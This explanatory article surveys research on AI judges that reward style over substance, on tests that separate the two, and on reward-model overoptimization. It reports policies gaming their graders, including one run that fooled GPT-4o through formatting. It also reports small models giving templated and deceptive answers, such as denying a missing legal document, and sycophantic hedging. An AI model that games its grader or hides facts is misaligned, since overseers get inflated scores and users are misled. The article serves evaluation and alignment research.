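Training had almost no effect on emotional validation, meaning language that reassures the user. By the model's own scoring, 98.1% of its answers contained such language before training and 97.6% did afterward. The arguments it trained on were philosophical essays, which had no user to reassure. Reassurance and hedging can therefore change independently, although both can sound like caution.

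Less hedging may be an improvement. Cheng and colleagues compared eight models from 2024 and 2025 with people who answered the same requests for personal advice. The models used indirect language in 87% of their answers, and the people in 20%. Cheng and colleagues also found that the preference datasets developers use in training tend to reward socially sycophantic behavior. A judge of argument quality may therefore reduce hedging that training on other preferences had encouraged.

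How a model's answers change seems to depend on what the judge rewards. In Constitutional AI, several principles favored kindness, and over-trained policies expressed too much of it. In the DeepMind experiment, the judge rewarded strong arguments, and the policy became more forceful. A judge given the approved answer about the late painkiller might instead lead a policy to write sympathetic openings and paragraphs that balance two sides. A tester who only counted caveats would miss the change in the DeepMind policy, or might mistake it for a gain in clarity.

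### An apologetic formula on truthful answers

A repeated phrase can also appear in a good answer. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) is about honesty, not moral advice. In each scenario, a model has sensitive information, such as that a factory employs children, and someone asks it a related question. The model can answer truthfully by disclosing the fact or deceptively by hiding it.

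The researchers simulated a cheap evaluator that prefers a convincing lie to the truth, and added a lie detector that uses the model's internal activity. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. They used these values to calculate the probability of choosing a deceptive answer over a truthful one. An undetected lie was chosen about 73% of the time, from e² / (e² + e¹), and a detected lie only about 12%. They trained a reward model on these choices and then trained the policy on its scores.

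Afterward, they asked GPT-4o to look for templates in the policies' answers. Their smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, began nearly every answer with "Unfortunately", followed by "I must inform you" or "I must disclose", and later turned to another point with "However". Many of these answers were truthful. In the factory scenario, a hacker presses the model to deny the child labor, but the model reports that the factory illegally employs children under 14. It then follows the template by adding a "However" that introduces an irrelevant maintenance plan for the following week.

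Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a stylistic shortcut that earned high rewards regardless of content. To confirm this, someone would have to score the same answers with and without the opening.

Another possible explanation is the training material. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned each model to imitate the answers that won the simulated comparisons, and many of the scenarios involved bad news. "Unfortunately, I must disclose" is a natural way to begin an honest answer about bad news. Even before reinforcement learning, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters opened one truthful answer in almost the same words. If this explanation is right, the small model copied the style of honest answers, which usually suited the facts but would not fit when a user asked about something that was going well.

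The smallest Llama model had a different template, and its content was often much worse. It tended to end its answers with an offer such as "Would you like more details?", even after lies. When a lawyer asked about evidence before an audit, it replied that everything was reliable and preserved, although it had information that a legal document was missing. GPT-4o scored this model 0.25 and the small Qwen model 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1 for templates and odd text, so the score is a poor guide to which model's answers were truthful.

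If a model opens every piece of moral advice with sympathy, much as it might add a disclaimer to satisfy a rubric item, this shows that it has learned a habit but doesn't show whether the advice is sound.

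## How do paraphrase and style-swap tests separate style from substance?

To find out whether a judge is rewarding style or substance, a tester has to change one and hold the other fixed. Comparing the scores of answers that happen to have the approved phrasing with those that don't isn't enough, because the two groups may also differ in their advice.

| Procedure | What the tester does | Good result | What it tests |
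|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase test | Rewords an answer and scores it again | The score stays the same | The judge |
| Style stripping | Removes the approved style from the policy's answers and scores them again | The scores barely change | The judge, on answers that training produced |
| Style swap | Puts the approved style on unsound answers and a plain style on sound ones | The sound answers still score higher | The judge |
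| Fact change | Adds or removes a decisive fact in the user's question | The advice changes | The policy |

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) states the idea behind the paraphrase test as an equation:

average score of T(answer) = average score of the answer

Here T is any change that keeps the answer's facts and logic. The equation uses averages because a judge may score the same text differently on different runs. The tester therefore scores the original several times, scores several rewordings, and looks for a gap larger than the usual variation between runs.

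A paraphrase test can still miss a judge's preference for a particular tone. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) told their paraphrasing model to keep the style of the text. Such a model might turn "this is a hard position to be in" into "you're in a difficult spot", and a judge that favors sympathy would score the two alike. The test detects a preference for particular words, but to detect a preference for sympathy, the tester has to remove the sympathy.

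Style stripping measures how much of a gain in score depends on style. Suppose a policy's average score rises from 6 to 8 during training. The tester strips the approved style from its early and late answers, and the averages become 5.5 and 6. The stripped answers improved by half a point instead of two, so three quarters of the apparent gain depended on the style.

A tester can remove an answer's layout simply by deleting the formatting. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) collected answers with a feature such as bold type, removed the feature, and asked judges to choose between the two versions. An unbiased judge would choose each version half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose the bold version in 89.5% of 200 pairs.

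More recent judges have similar preferences. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five judges the same content with formatting and as plain prose, and four of them strongly favored the formatted version. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose it 73 to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. The human figure is a useful comparison because formatting can help readers, so a judge may reasonably give some credit for style. The tester needs to know how much credit the judge gives, and whether it can outweigh bad advice.

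### The nurse case in four versions

To measure both effects, the tester needs four answers to the same question. In the case of the nurse whose colleague seems drunk, two of them already exist. The copied answer is unsound and has the approved style, and the answer that begins "Tell the charge nurse now" is sound and plain. The tester writes the missing combinations. This one is sound and has the approved style:

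> You clearly care about your patients and your colleague, and this is a hard position to be in. But she may be drunk and she is still giving out medicines, so the charge nurse needs to hear from you now. The incident report can wait until your colleague is off the ward. Policies on reports differ between hospitals, so it's worth checking yours.

And this one is unsound and plain:

> Speak to her privately and ask her to file a report. If she hasn't by the end of the week, file it yourself.

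Suppose the judge gives these scores, which are invented:

| | Approved style | Plain style |
|---|---|---|
| Sound advice | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| Unsound advice | 7.0 | 4.5 |

The style effect is the average gain from adding the style, and the substance effect is the average gain from making the advice sound:

- Style effect: [(8.5 − 6.5) + (7.0 − 4.5)] / 2 = 2.25
- Substance effect: [(8.5 − 7.0) + (6.5 − 4.5)] / 2 = 1.75

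This judge gives more credit for the approved style than for advice that gets a drunk nurse off the ward. It scores the unsound answer in the approved style 7 and the sound answer in the plain style 6.5. The 0.5 margin equals the style effect minus the substance effect, as it would for any four scores, so a tester who compares only those two answers learns which effect is larger but not the size of either. A judge with a style effect of 0.6 and a substance effect of 0.1 would produce the same margin, even though the soundness of the advice would barely affect its scores.

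An ordinary accuracy test would miss the problem. When both answers have the same style, this judge picks the sound one every time. It also does so when the sound answer has the approved style and the unsound one is plain, which is the most likely combination in a collection of approved and rejected answers. It fails only when the unsound answer has the approved style and the sound one is plain.

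The style also adds more to the unsound answer (2.5 points) than to the sound one (2.0), so the sound answer beats the unsound one by 2.0 points when both are plain but by only 1.5 when both have the approved style. In a single case, this could be a quirk of the four texts. If it held across many cases, it would mean the style earns a bonus and also makes bad advice harder for the judge to detect.

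A policy trained on these scores would do best by writing a sound answer in the approved style. Training does harm when none of the policy's answers to a prompt is both sound and in that style, because it then favors an answer that only copies the style over a sound one written plainly.

### Tests of real judges

Several experiments have found that style affects some judges' scores as much as substance does, or more. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) altered one model's answers and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. Rewriting the answers in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone cut the model's score by 96%, and compressing them cut it by 63%. Changing one important fact in each answer cut it by only 13%. However, the comparison depends on how large each change is, since a sarcastic tone runs through a whole answer and a wrong fact may occupy one sentence. This also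 applies to the nurse example, where a milder style or worse advice would have changed the effects.

Wu and colleagues tested ten reward models that were near the top of the RewardBench benchmark in December 2024. Each RewardBench item pairs a better answer with a worse one, and a model's accuracy is how often it scores the better one higher. The researchers applied 28 kinds of change, from paraphrases to typing errors. They usually made the same change to both answers and checked whether the model's choice stayed the same. Raw scores are harder to interpret, because wrapping an answer in quotation marks makes it slightly worse, so a lower score could be fair. Wrapping both answers shouldn't change which one scores higher.

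Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of one leading model from 91% to 75%. In the mathematics items, every correct answer put its result in a box and every wrong one put it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats lowered the same model's accuracy from 95% to 73%. The swap didn't affect another model, so not every model relied on format. The most drastic change, made to programming answers, labeled each line of the correct code "bad" and each line of the wrong code "good", which reduced one model's accuracy from 96% to 10%. Labeling both "bad" reduced it only to 90%, so the conflict between label and content is what misled the model.

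Wu and colleagues also tried to train a more robust reward model. They paraphrased each answer in the training data and made the following quantity as small as possible:

(score − target rating)² + 10 × (score − score of the paraphrase)²

The added term penalizes the model for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently. On chat items, the full set of changes lowered a normally trained model's accuracy by 15.3 percentage points and the new model's by 7.9. The improvement extended to kinds of change the model hadn't trained on. On safety items, the new model's accuracy fell less than the normal model's, but it was lower both before the changes (78.9% against 84.6%) and after them (73.1% against 75.3%). The results are now mainly of historical interest, because most of the models date from 2024 and have between 3 and 27 billion parameters.

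Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, carried out something close to the full two-by-two test, though on scientific ideas. They took 600 ideas from conference papers and had DeepSeek-V3 write different versions of each. Some versions changed only the presentation, for example by adding a grand vision or excessive confidence. Others removed the supporting detail, introduced a logical flaw or added real information. The researchers used three measures:

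- The Style Bias Index is the average size of the gap between a styled version's score and a paraphrase's score. It is lower for a judge that ignores style.
- The Substance Recognition Rate is how often the judge gives the idea with better substance a higher score. Ties count as failures.
- The Adversarial Win Rate is how often a strong idea in plain words beats a weak one in persuasive style, so the judge in the nurse example would fail it.

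The table gives averages for four general-purpose judges, each tested with and without background literature.

| Method | Style Bias Index | Substance Recognition Rate | Adversarial Win Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.566 | 50.4% | 55.4% |
| Judge told to consider the influence of style | 0.581 | 55.1% | 57.1% |
| Judge given notes on style by a strong language model | 0.999 | 56.0% | 85.3% |
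| Judge given notes on style by a small trained model | 0.501 | 75.9% | 89.9% |

Telling the judges to watch for style made little difference. Notes from a strong language model made the judges much better at resisting persuasive presentation, but their scores then varied more with style, which Ji and colleagues suspect was overcorrection. A small model trained to identify the style and generate guidance on discounting it gave the best balance. It helped mostly by improving the judges' recognition of substance, and the Style Bias Index fell only slightly.

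Judges differed widely, which the averages don't show. Without background literature, Qwen3.5-4B chose the strong idea in plain words 94% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B chose it 1% of the time.

The three measures have to be read together. OpenReviewer, a judge that specializes in scientific papers, had a Style Bias Index of only 0.078 when it received a fixed set of background literature, so it would have looked excellent on a paraphrase test alone. But its results on the other two measures were zero, because it gave nearly everything the same score.

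The Style Bias Index also has weaknesses. It ignores the direction of a change, so random variation in the scores raises it even if the judge has no consistent preference for any style. Of the five qualities the judges scored, clarity scores changed most with style, which may sometimes be fair, since a verbose version of an idea can be less clear.

### An accidental exploit

Those experiments tested judges without training a policy on their scores. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) used a reformatting test to explain a training run that had gone wrong. The project used GRPO to teach four small models, three from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, when to decline to answer. It trained each model on four mixtures of tasks, for 16 runs in total.

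One mixture contained only factual questions from the HotpotQA dataset. GPT-4o compared each answer with the known correct one and gave a reward of 1 if it judged the answer correct and 0 otherwise. It also graded the models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that Su had kept out of training.

Nothing unusual happened in 15 of the 16 runs. In the other, which trained Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA alone, GPT-4o marked about 5% of the SimpleQA answers correct for the first 400 steps, but the figure rose to about 95% within a few hundred more. Such a sudden jump on questions outside the training data looked more like an exploit than learning.

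Su then took a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions from the end of training and searched each response for the correct answer or its main words. GPT-4o had marked 31.3% of the responses correct, but only 6.7% contained the correct answer. Before training, the figures were 5.3% and 8.0%. Su doesn't explain why the fixed sample gave a much lower figure than the training curve, but the sample alone shows a clear gap between GPT-4o's grades and the search results. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o marked 50.7% correct and 16.0% contained the answer.

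Random grading errors couldn't account for this. When GPT-4o graded the same responses five more times, the overall result varied by about one percentage point, and 95 to 97% of the individual grades never changed. The responses stood out in how they looked. On HotpotQA, 59% had section headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had an invented "Key context" section, compared with at most 13%. They were also longer and used more bold type and bullet points.

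To test whether formatting affected GPT-4o's grades, Su had GPT-4o add headings and bullet points to several models' responses without changing the answers, then grade them again. Su repeated the test with GPT-5 doing the reformatting. The table shows the share of responses GPT-4o marked correct before reformatting and the change in percentage points afterward.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Questions | Marked correct at first | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by GPT-5 |
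|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | SimpleQA | 5.3% | +12.0 | +14.7 |
| Trained on mathematics only | SimpleQA | 3.3% | +11.3 | – |
| Trained on a mixture | SimpleQA | 4.7% | +12.0 | +17.3 |
| **Exploiting model** | SimpleQA | 31.3% | +10.0 | −1.3 |
| Before training | HotpotQA | 24.0% | +7.3 | +12.0 |
| Trained on a mixture | HotpotQA | 24.0% | +12.7 | +15.3 |
| **Exploiting model** | HotpotQA | 50.7% | −4.0 | −5.3 |

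Reformatting raised the other models' scores by 7 to 17 points but lowered the exploiting model's score in three of its four tests. Su concludes that this model was already using the style GPT-4o scored highest, so any change lowered its score. In the fourth test, however, GPT-4o's reformatting raised the model's SimpleQA score by 10 points, almost as much as it raised the other models' scores, so at least on those questions the model's style could still be improved.

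The test is good evidence that presentation affects this judge, but it doesn't explain the whole exploit. Reformatting brought the untrained model to at most 20% on SimpleQA, well short of 31.3%, so the policy had probably learned something more specific than headings and bullet points. The "Key context" sections also added claims, so they changed more than the formatting. Removing these sections, headings and bullet points from the exploiting model's responses would have been a more direct test than adding structure to the untrained model's. The reformatting model could also have added correct answers it knew, and Su doesn't report how many reformatted responses contained the correct answer.

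The judge's instructions were the full SimpleQA grading prompt, with worked examples for each grade and detailed rules for borderline answers. Su later replaced it with a five-line prompt for checking only whether the given answer means the same as the correct one, and has not seen the exploit in any run since. This doesn't establish that the worked examples made the judge easier to game, because other things changed too. The new prompt also dropped the detailed rules and one of the three grades, and Su made the judge's output shorter and less random at the same time. The later runs also used different models and data.

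The exploit was also rare to begin with. Of the original 16 runs, 12 used this judge, and the exploit appeared in one of those. If each later run had the same one-in-12 chance under the old prompt, ten runs in a row would still avoid the exploit about 42% of the time. Su doesn't say how many later runs there were. Su also doesn't trace the policy's headings and bullet points to the worked examples, so the case shows that a policy learned a style its judge favored, but not that it copied approved answers.

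Su could expose the exploit quickly because each question had a known answer to search for. To expose it in moral advice, a tester would need people or a reference judge.

### When the rewrite changes more than the style

A language model that rewrites an answer usually leaves traces of its own style. It may correct the grammar, smooth the phrasing or lengthen the text, and the judge may react to those changes instead of the intended one. To correct for this, *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) proposed rewriting the answer twice and comparing the two rewrites.

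An experiment with film reviews shows why it helps to rewrite a text twice. The researchers added typing errors only to reviews that began with a vowel, then measured how much the opening letter affected a reward model's score. It should have had no effect. One review full of errors scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, fixing the errors without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing only these two versions would suggest that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by two points. But when GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites were free of errors, so comparing them correctly showed that the opening letter had no effect.

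The same procedure would work for the approved style. Suppose the plain, sound answer to the nurse scores 6.5, and a rewrite in the approved style scores 8.5. The tester has the same model turn the rewrite back into plain prose, and the result scores 7.0. Of the 2-point gain, 1.5 points then came from the style and half a point from the model's general polishing.

Reber and colleagues tested the correction against a simpler method that compares the average scores of answers with and without a feature. For several leading reward models, the simpler method gave much larger effects for length. The researchers suggest that the well-known preference for long answers may be mostly an artifact of such comparisons.

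The double rewrite provably gives the right average effect under two assumptions. The accidental changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must add the same amount to the score whatever the style and content. Rewriting moral advice could easily violate the first assumption. A model that makes an answer more sympathetic might soften "tell the charge nurse now" to "you may want to tell the charge nurse". If it restores "now" when it makes the answer plain again, the measured effect of style will include the loss of urgency. If it keeps the softer wording, both rewrites will give the same softened advice instead of the original.

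The tester has to check that each rewrite means the same as the original. In the study by Ji and colleagues, two annotators found that about 93% of the style rewrites they checked kept the scientific substance. For the most heavily hyped version, the figure was 87.5%, so one rewrite in eight had changed more than the style. A text-similarity score is a weak substitute for this check, since replacing "now" with "this week" can change the advice while barely changing the text. For moral advice, a better method is to have someone who hasn't seen the scores write down who should do what, how soon and based on which facts, according to each version. If the two summaries differ, the tester should discard the pair. Another language model could do most of this work, with people checking a sample.

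The finished set of answers also needs a check, because style can still reveal which ones are sound. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test of whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, used a simple statistical classifier given only features of style. The classifier never identified the better answers with more than 65% accuracy. In a well-made style swap, it should do no better than chance. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) makes the test harder by rewriting pairs so that the worse answer looks more polished. A judge could still pass by always choosing the less polished answer, so the set should also contain pairs in which the polished answer is better.

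Instead of rewriting the answer, a tester can place it under a different question. The copied reply to the nurse would be reasonable advice about a sober colleague who made one harmless mistake. The tester shows the judge the same words under both questions, so rewriting can't affect the scores. If the score is still 7 when the colleague is slurring her words, the judge is ignoring the decisive fact.

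### Changing the facts for the policy

Even a thorough test of the judge doesn't show what the policy has learned. Reber and colleagues note that it isn't clear how a reward model's sensitivity to some feature affects a model trained on its scores. The policy needs a separate test, in which the tester changes the user's question and reads the policy's response.

For the nurse case, the tester writes one message that mentions the alcohol and slurred speech, another that leaves them out, and a third that keeps them but changes something irrelevant. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva produced this last kind of change by instructing a language model to alter exactly one morally irrelevant detail, such as the weather, while leaving relationships, intentions and outcomes alone and changing no more than a tenth of the text.

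The policy then answers each message many times, and the tester records how often it advises acting at once. A policy that responds to the facts might do so in 90% of its answers when the colleague seems drunk, whatever the weather, and in 10% when she doesn't. One that has learned a stock reply might do so in 5% of its answers in every case. The tester should record only the advice, because Kilov and colleagues found that irrelevant changes can alter the form of an answer.

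A test needs more than one wording of each message. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested nine models on three dilemmas in which the model is an agent that must either act or hold back. In one, a system that monitors an industrial site detects a chemical leak. The engineer asks it to intervene, but its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval. The researchers wrote the dilemma at five levels of harm, from a contained breach to the poisoning of a nature reserve and a school, and paraphrased each level five ways. They ran every combination 100 times.

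Paraphrasing alone changed how often a model took the action by up to 99 percentage points, and eight of the nine models had a gap of more than 50 points in at least one dilemma. A tester who used one wording that mentioned the alcohol and a different one that didn't could easily mistake the effect of the wording for moral sensitivity, or miss real sensitivity. It is safer to write several wordings, delete only the decisive fact from each, and average the differences.

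A model can be sensitive to both wording and facts. In a dilemma about selling an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model with the 99-point gap, recommended the upgrade 96% of the time when the extra cost was trivial and 2% of the time when it was half her monthly pension.

In the remaining dilemma, the same model was consistent but inflexible. A customer of a financial service asked how the company used personal data, and the agent could answer directly or link to the published policy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always answered directly, which is defensible. Libert and colleagues then changed the facts so that the legal team reported errors in the internal documents and the customer preferred to read the policy online. The model still gave the details itself. A paraphrase test would have missed this inflexibility, which appeared only when the facts changed. The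 study covers three dilemmas and single yes-or-no actions, but it shows why testers have to vary the wording and the facts together.

Libert and colleagues advise using such measures to evaluate models, not to reward them, because a model could score well by following rigid rules. The experiment by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues supports this advice, since their policy became more consistent but did not judge better.

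### Rewriting the approved examples

None of these tests can show where a style came from. If a policy opens every answer with sympathy, it may have copied the approved examples, but it might also have learned that the judge prefers sympathy regardless of the examples, or had the habit before training. To check whether the style came from the examples, a developer would have to change the style of the examples, train the policy again, and see whether its style changes to match.

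The developer starts with a set of approved answers in the usual style, with sympathetic openings, two-sided paragraphs and a closing caveat. A writer then redoes each one in a different style, perhaps opening with the recommendation and ending with a question, but keeps the same verdict and reasons. People check that only the style has changed. The developer trains one policy with a judge given the original answers, a second with a judge given the rewritten ones, and a third with a judge given the same principles but no examples. Everything else stays the same, including the starting model and prompts, and the developer trains each version several times because results vary by chance.

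Suppose the starting model opens 30% of its answers with sympathy. After training, the figure is 70% with the original examples and 45% with either the rewritten examples or none. The original examples would account for 25 points of the increase, and the other 15 would come from the judge's own preferences or some other effect of training. If only the policy trained with the rewritten examples also began to end its answers with questions, that would be further evidence of copying. If all three policies reached 70%, the examples would not be the cause. The fact-change test would show whether the policies had learned any of the judgment in the examples along with the style.

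Nobody appears to have published this experiment. In a similar design, Kim and Choi trained otherwise identical policies under judges that favored different animals, but they set the judges' preferences directly. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues ran the closest test of material that goes into a judge. They removed every answer with bold type or lists from a reward model's training data, then added a few pairs of answers that were identical except that the preferred one had that formatting.

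Very few added pairs were enough to shift the reward model's preferences. It chose the version with bold type 57.5% of the time with no added pairs, and 88% of the time when pairs with bold type made up 0.7% of the data. The same proportion of pairs with lists raised its preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. Policies trained on the choices of a reward model that favored bold type also used more of it. Methods that kept collecting new answers during training increased the use of these formats more than a method that used one fixed batch.

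Even the reward model without added pairs led its policy to use more bold type and lists than before. The proposed experiment therefore needs a judge with no examples. Otherwise, the developer might blame the examples for a trend that would have occurred without them.

Each planted pair differed only in format, so format was the only thing the reward model could learn from it. But an approved answer about the late painkiller contains both a style and a moral judgment, and a capable judge might learn mostly from the judgment. The study also involved no moral questions and no examples in a judge's prompt.

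A developer could first run a smaller test that doesn't involve training a policy. The judge scores the four answers to the nurse's question twice, once with the original examples in its prompt and once with the rewritten ones. If sympathetic openings earn 2.25 points with the original examples and only 0.5 with the rewritten ones, the examples are influencing how the judge scores those openings. The full experiment would then be worth running, because a policy trained on those scores could learn to copy the examples' style.

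## How is style copying related to reward-model overoptimization?

A policy that copies the approved style earns higher scores without giving better advice. Researchers use the term overoptimization for training that pushes a policy so far toward high scores that its answers get worse. They have measured this on general instructions and summaries, not on moral advice, but the mathematics applies to any score that mixes style with substance.

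### The rise and fall of true quality

Measuring how true quality changes as the score rises takes many human ratings, which are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as true quality. They generated 100,000 pairs of answers and marked the answer with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these preferences, optimized policies against the proxies, and tracked the gold score.

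They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, so the policy itself never changes. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the policy's weights. They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If the starting policy's average gold score is zero, the gold score follows these curves:

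best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

A larger α makes quality rise faster, and a larger β makes it start falling sooner. Both coefficients depend on the method and the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score is β × d.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n. These values are invented, but they give a curve of the right shape:

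| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak is at d = 1 / (2 × 0.25) = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 answers. Choosing from 60,000 gives a worse result than choosing from 10, although the proxy score is higher.

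Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula fits well over most of the range but can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. Using a policy with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion hardly changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked.

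Policies at the same KL divergence had the same gold score with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. This result may depend on the training settings.

One test question asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Given 10 answers, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Given 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which scored −0.34, and given 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole, which scored 0.55. Results on individual questions are much noisier than the average curve. The gold scores, which the experiment treats as the truth, also come from a model.

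Performance also rises and then falls in methods that have no separate reward model. Direct preference optimization and similar methods train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three such methods on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 judging the results. The policies' win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results well, although a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. When the limit on KL divergence was loose, the policies did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data.

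### How much of a high score is style

A simple model shows how style enters. Suppose a policy writes many answers to the nurse whose colleague seems drunk, and the judge's score for each is the sum of a substance term and a style term. If the two terms are independent and normally distributed, then on average:

substance above average = score above average × Var(substance) / [Var(substance) + Var(style)]

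The variance, Var, is the square of the standard deviation. Suppose substance has a standard deviation of 1 point and style has one of 2 points. The variances are then 1 and 4, so substance's share is 1/5. An answer that scores 5 points above average is typically 1 point better in substance, and the other 4 points come from style. Style varies only twice as much as substance, but it accounts for four fifths of the advantage because the shares depend on the squares of the standard deviations.

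If the judge picks the best of 100 answers, the winner will score about 5.6 points above average, with 1.1 of those points coming from substance. A judge that ignored style would have picked an answer 2.5 points above average in substance. With 10,000 answers to choose from, the judge that rewards style picks one that is 1.7 points above average in substance.

In this model, then, substance keeps rising, but more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues derive the formula and also conclude that independent normal error can't explain why their gold scores fell. Such error would lower α, making the curve less steep, but something else must make the curve turn downward.

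### When independence fails

Style and substance may compete. An answer that balances both sides has less room for "tell the charge nurse now", and a gentle tone can make an urgent instruction sound less urgent. If substance and style have correlation r, and their standard deviations are still 1 and 2, substance's share of a high score becomes (1 + 2r) / (5 + 4r).

| Correlation between style and substance | Substance's share | Typical substance of an answer scoring 4 points above average |
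|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.29 | 1.1 points above average |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.8 points above average |
| −0.5 | 0 | average |
| −0.75 | −0.25 | 1 point below average |

At a correlation of −0.5, selecting for high scores doesn't improve the substance of the advice, and below that it makes the advice worse. If the correlation is fixed, true quality rises steadily, stays flat or falls steadily as selection gets stronger. For quality to rise and then fall, the relationship between the score and true quality has to change as selection gets stronger.

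Gao and colleagues use answer length to explain how that can happen. Like PARED's discriminator, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length far beyond anything in its training data, where it no longer helps. The researchers think this kind of failure, known as extremal Goodhart, causes most of the fall they observed. (Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.)

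Gao and colleagues also describe a failure called causal Goodhart, which is closer to style copying. For example, longer answers may tend to be better only because informative answers tend to be long, so a policy can write longer answers without adding information. Similarly, in a collection of approved moral answers, a kind opening and sound judgment may go together because the same careful person wrote both. A policy that learns only the opening does not gain the judgment. Gao and colleagues expect causal Goodhart to behave much like independent error, so it would slow the improvement in quality without reversing it.

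Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the size of the largest errors matters too. If a proxy's errors are independent of true quality and very large ones are rare, as in a normal distribution, loosening the KL penalty lets true quality rise without limit (assuming quality itself has no upper limit). If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning huge ones are much more common than in a normal distribution, nearly all the highest scores come from huge errors, so selecting for ever higher scores leaves true quality where it started.

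They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found that the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. They therefore attribute the fall in Gao's experiments to dependence between error and quality. Heavy tails are also unlikely to be a problem for an AI judge that scores moral advice from 1 to 10, because the scale limits the size of any error, but the judge's errors could still depend on quality whatever scale it uses.

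Selecting answers with higher scores can lower true quality even when the judge is unbiased. In an example based on a case that Kwa and colleagues describe, true quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge scores answers exactly right unless their true quality is within 1 point of the average, in which case it adds a random error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Answers scoring above 1 have an average true quality of 0.74, those above 2 have 0.57, and those above 3 have 0.34. The average falls because excellent answers become scarce as the threshold rises, and middling answers with large positive errors make up more of those that pass.

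The copied reply to the nurse could be a middling answer of this kind. A judge might easily recognize outrageous and excellent replies, but score a stock reply anywhere from 4 to 9 depending on how it sounds.

### How much optimization a judge can support

Gao and colleagues found that more training data helped but had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If a proxy learns from M comparisons and the policy may move a KL divergence of K from its starting point, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly in proportion to

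√(the smaller of K and ln M)

The formula combines two limits, one of which comes from the KL budget. A policy with a budget of K can concentrate on roughly the best one in e^K of its answers. The best of N draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ lies about σ√(2 ln N) above the average, so with N = e^K the gain is at most about σ√(2K).

The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons include at most 2M different answers, and in this model the developer learns nothing from them about any other answer. However the developer uses the data, the policy can't be expected to do better than the best of those 2M answers, which is about σ√(2 ln 2M) above average. The full version also multiplies M by the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

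Aouad and colleagues also prove that a policy can come close to these limits. With M comparisons, a developer can compare every pair among about √(2M) answers and so rank them completely. The policy can then pick the highest-ranked answer that suits the prompt. Since the logarithm of √(2M) is half the logarithm of 2M, this method falls short of the limits by a factor of at most about 1.4. A similar result holds when the comparisons contain random mistakes.

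A reward model with 70 billion parameters provided the gold scores, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. The researchers trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each could reach on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers to each. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Across ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and optimization method, √(ln M) explained between 94.7% and 99.2%.

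This is strong evidence that returns to data diminish very quickly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises √(ln M) by only 40%. The evidence for the square root is weaker, because plain ln M explained 99.0% for the smallest proxy and did slightly better than √(ln M) when the labels were noisy. The researchers have not yet tested the law by training a policy, because they selected or reweighted answers from a fixed one.

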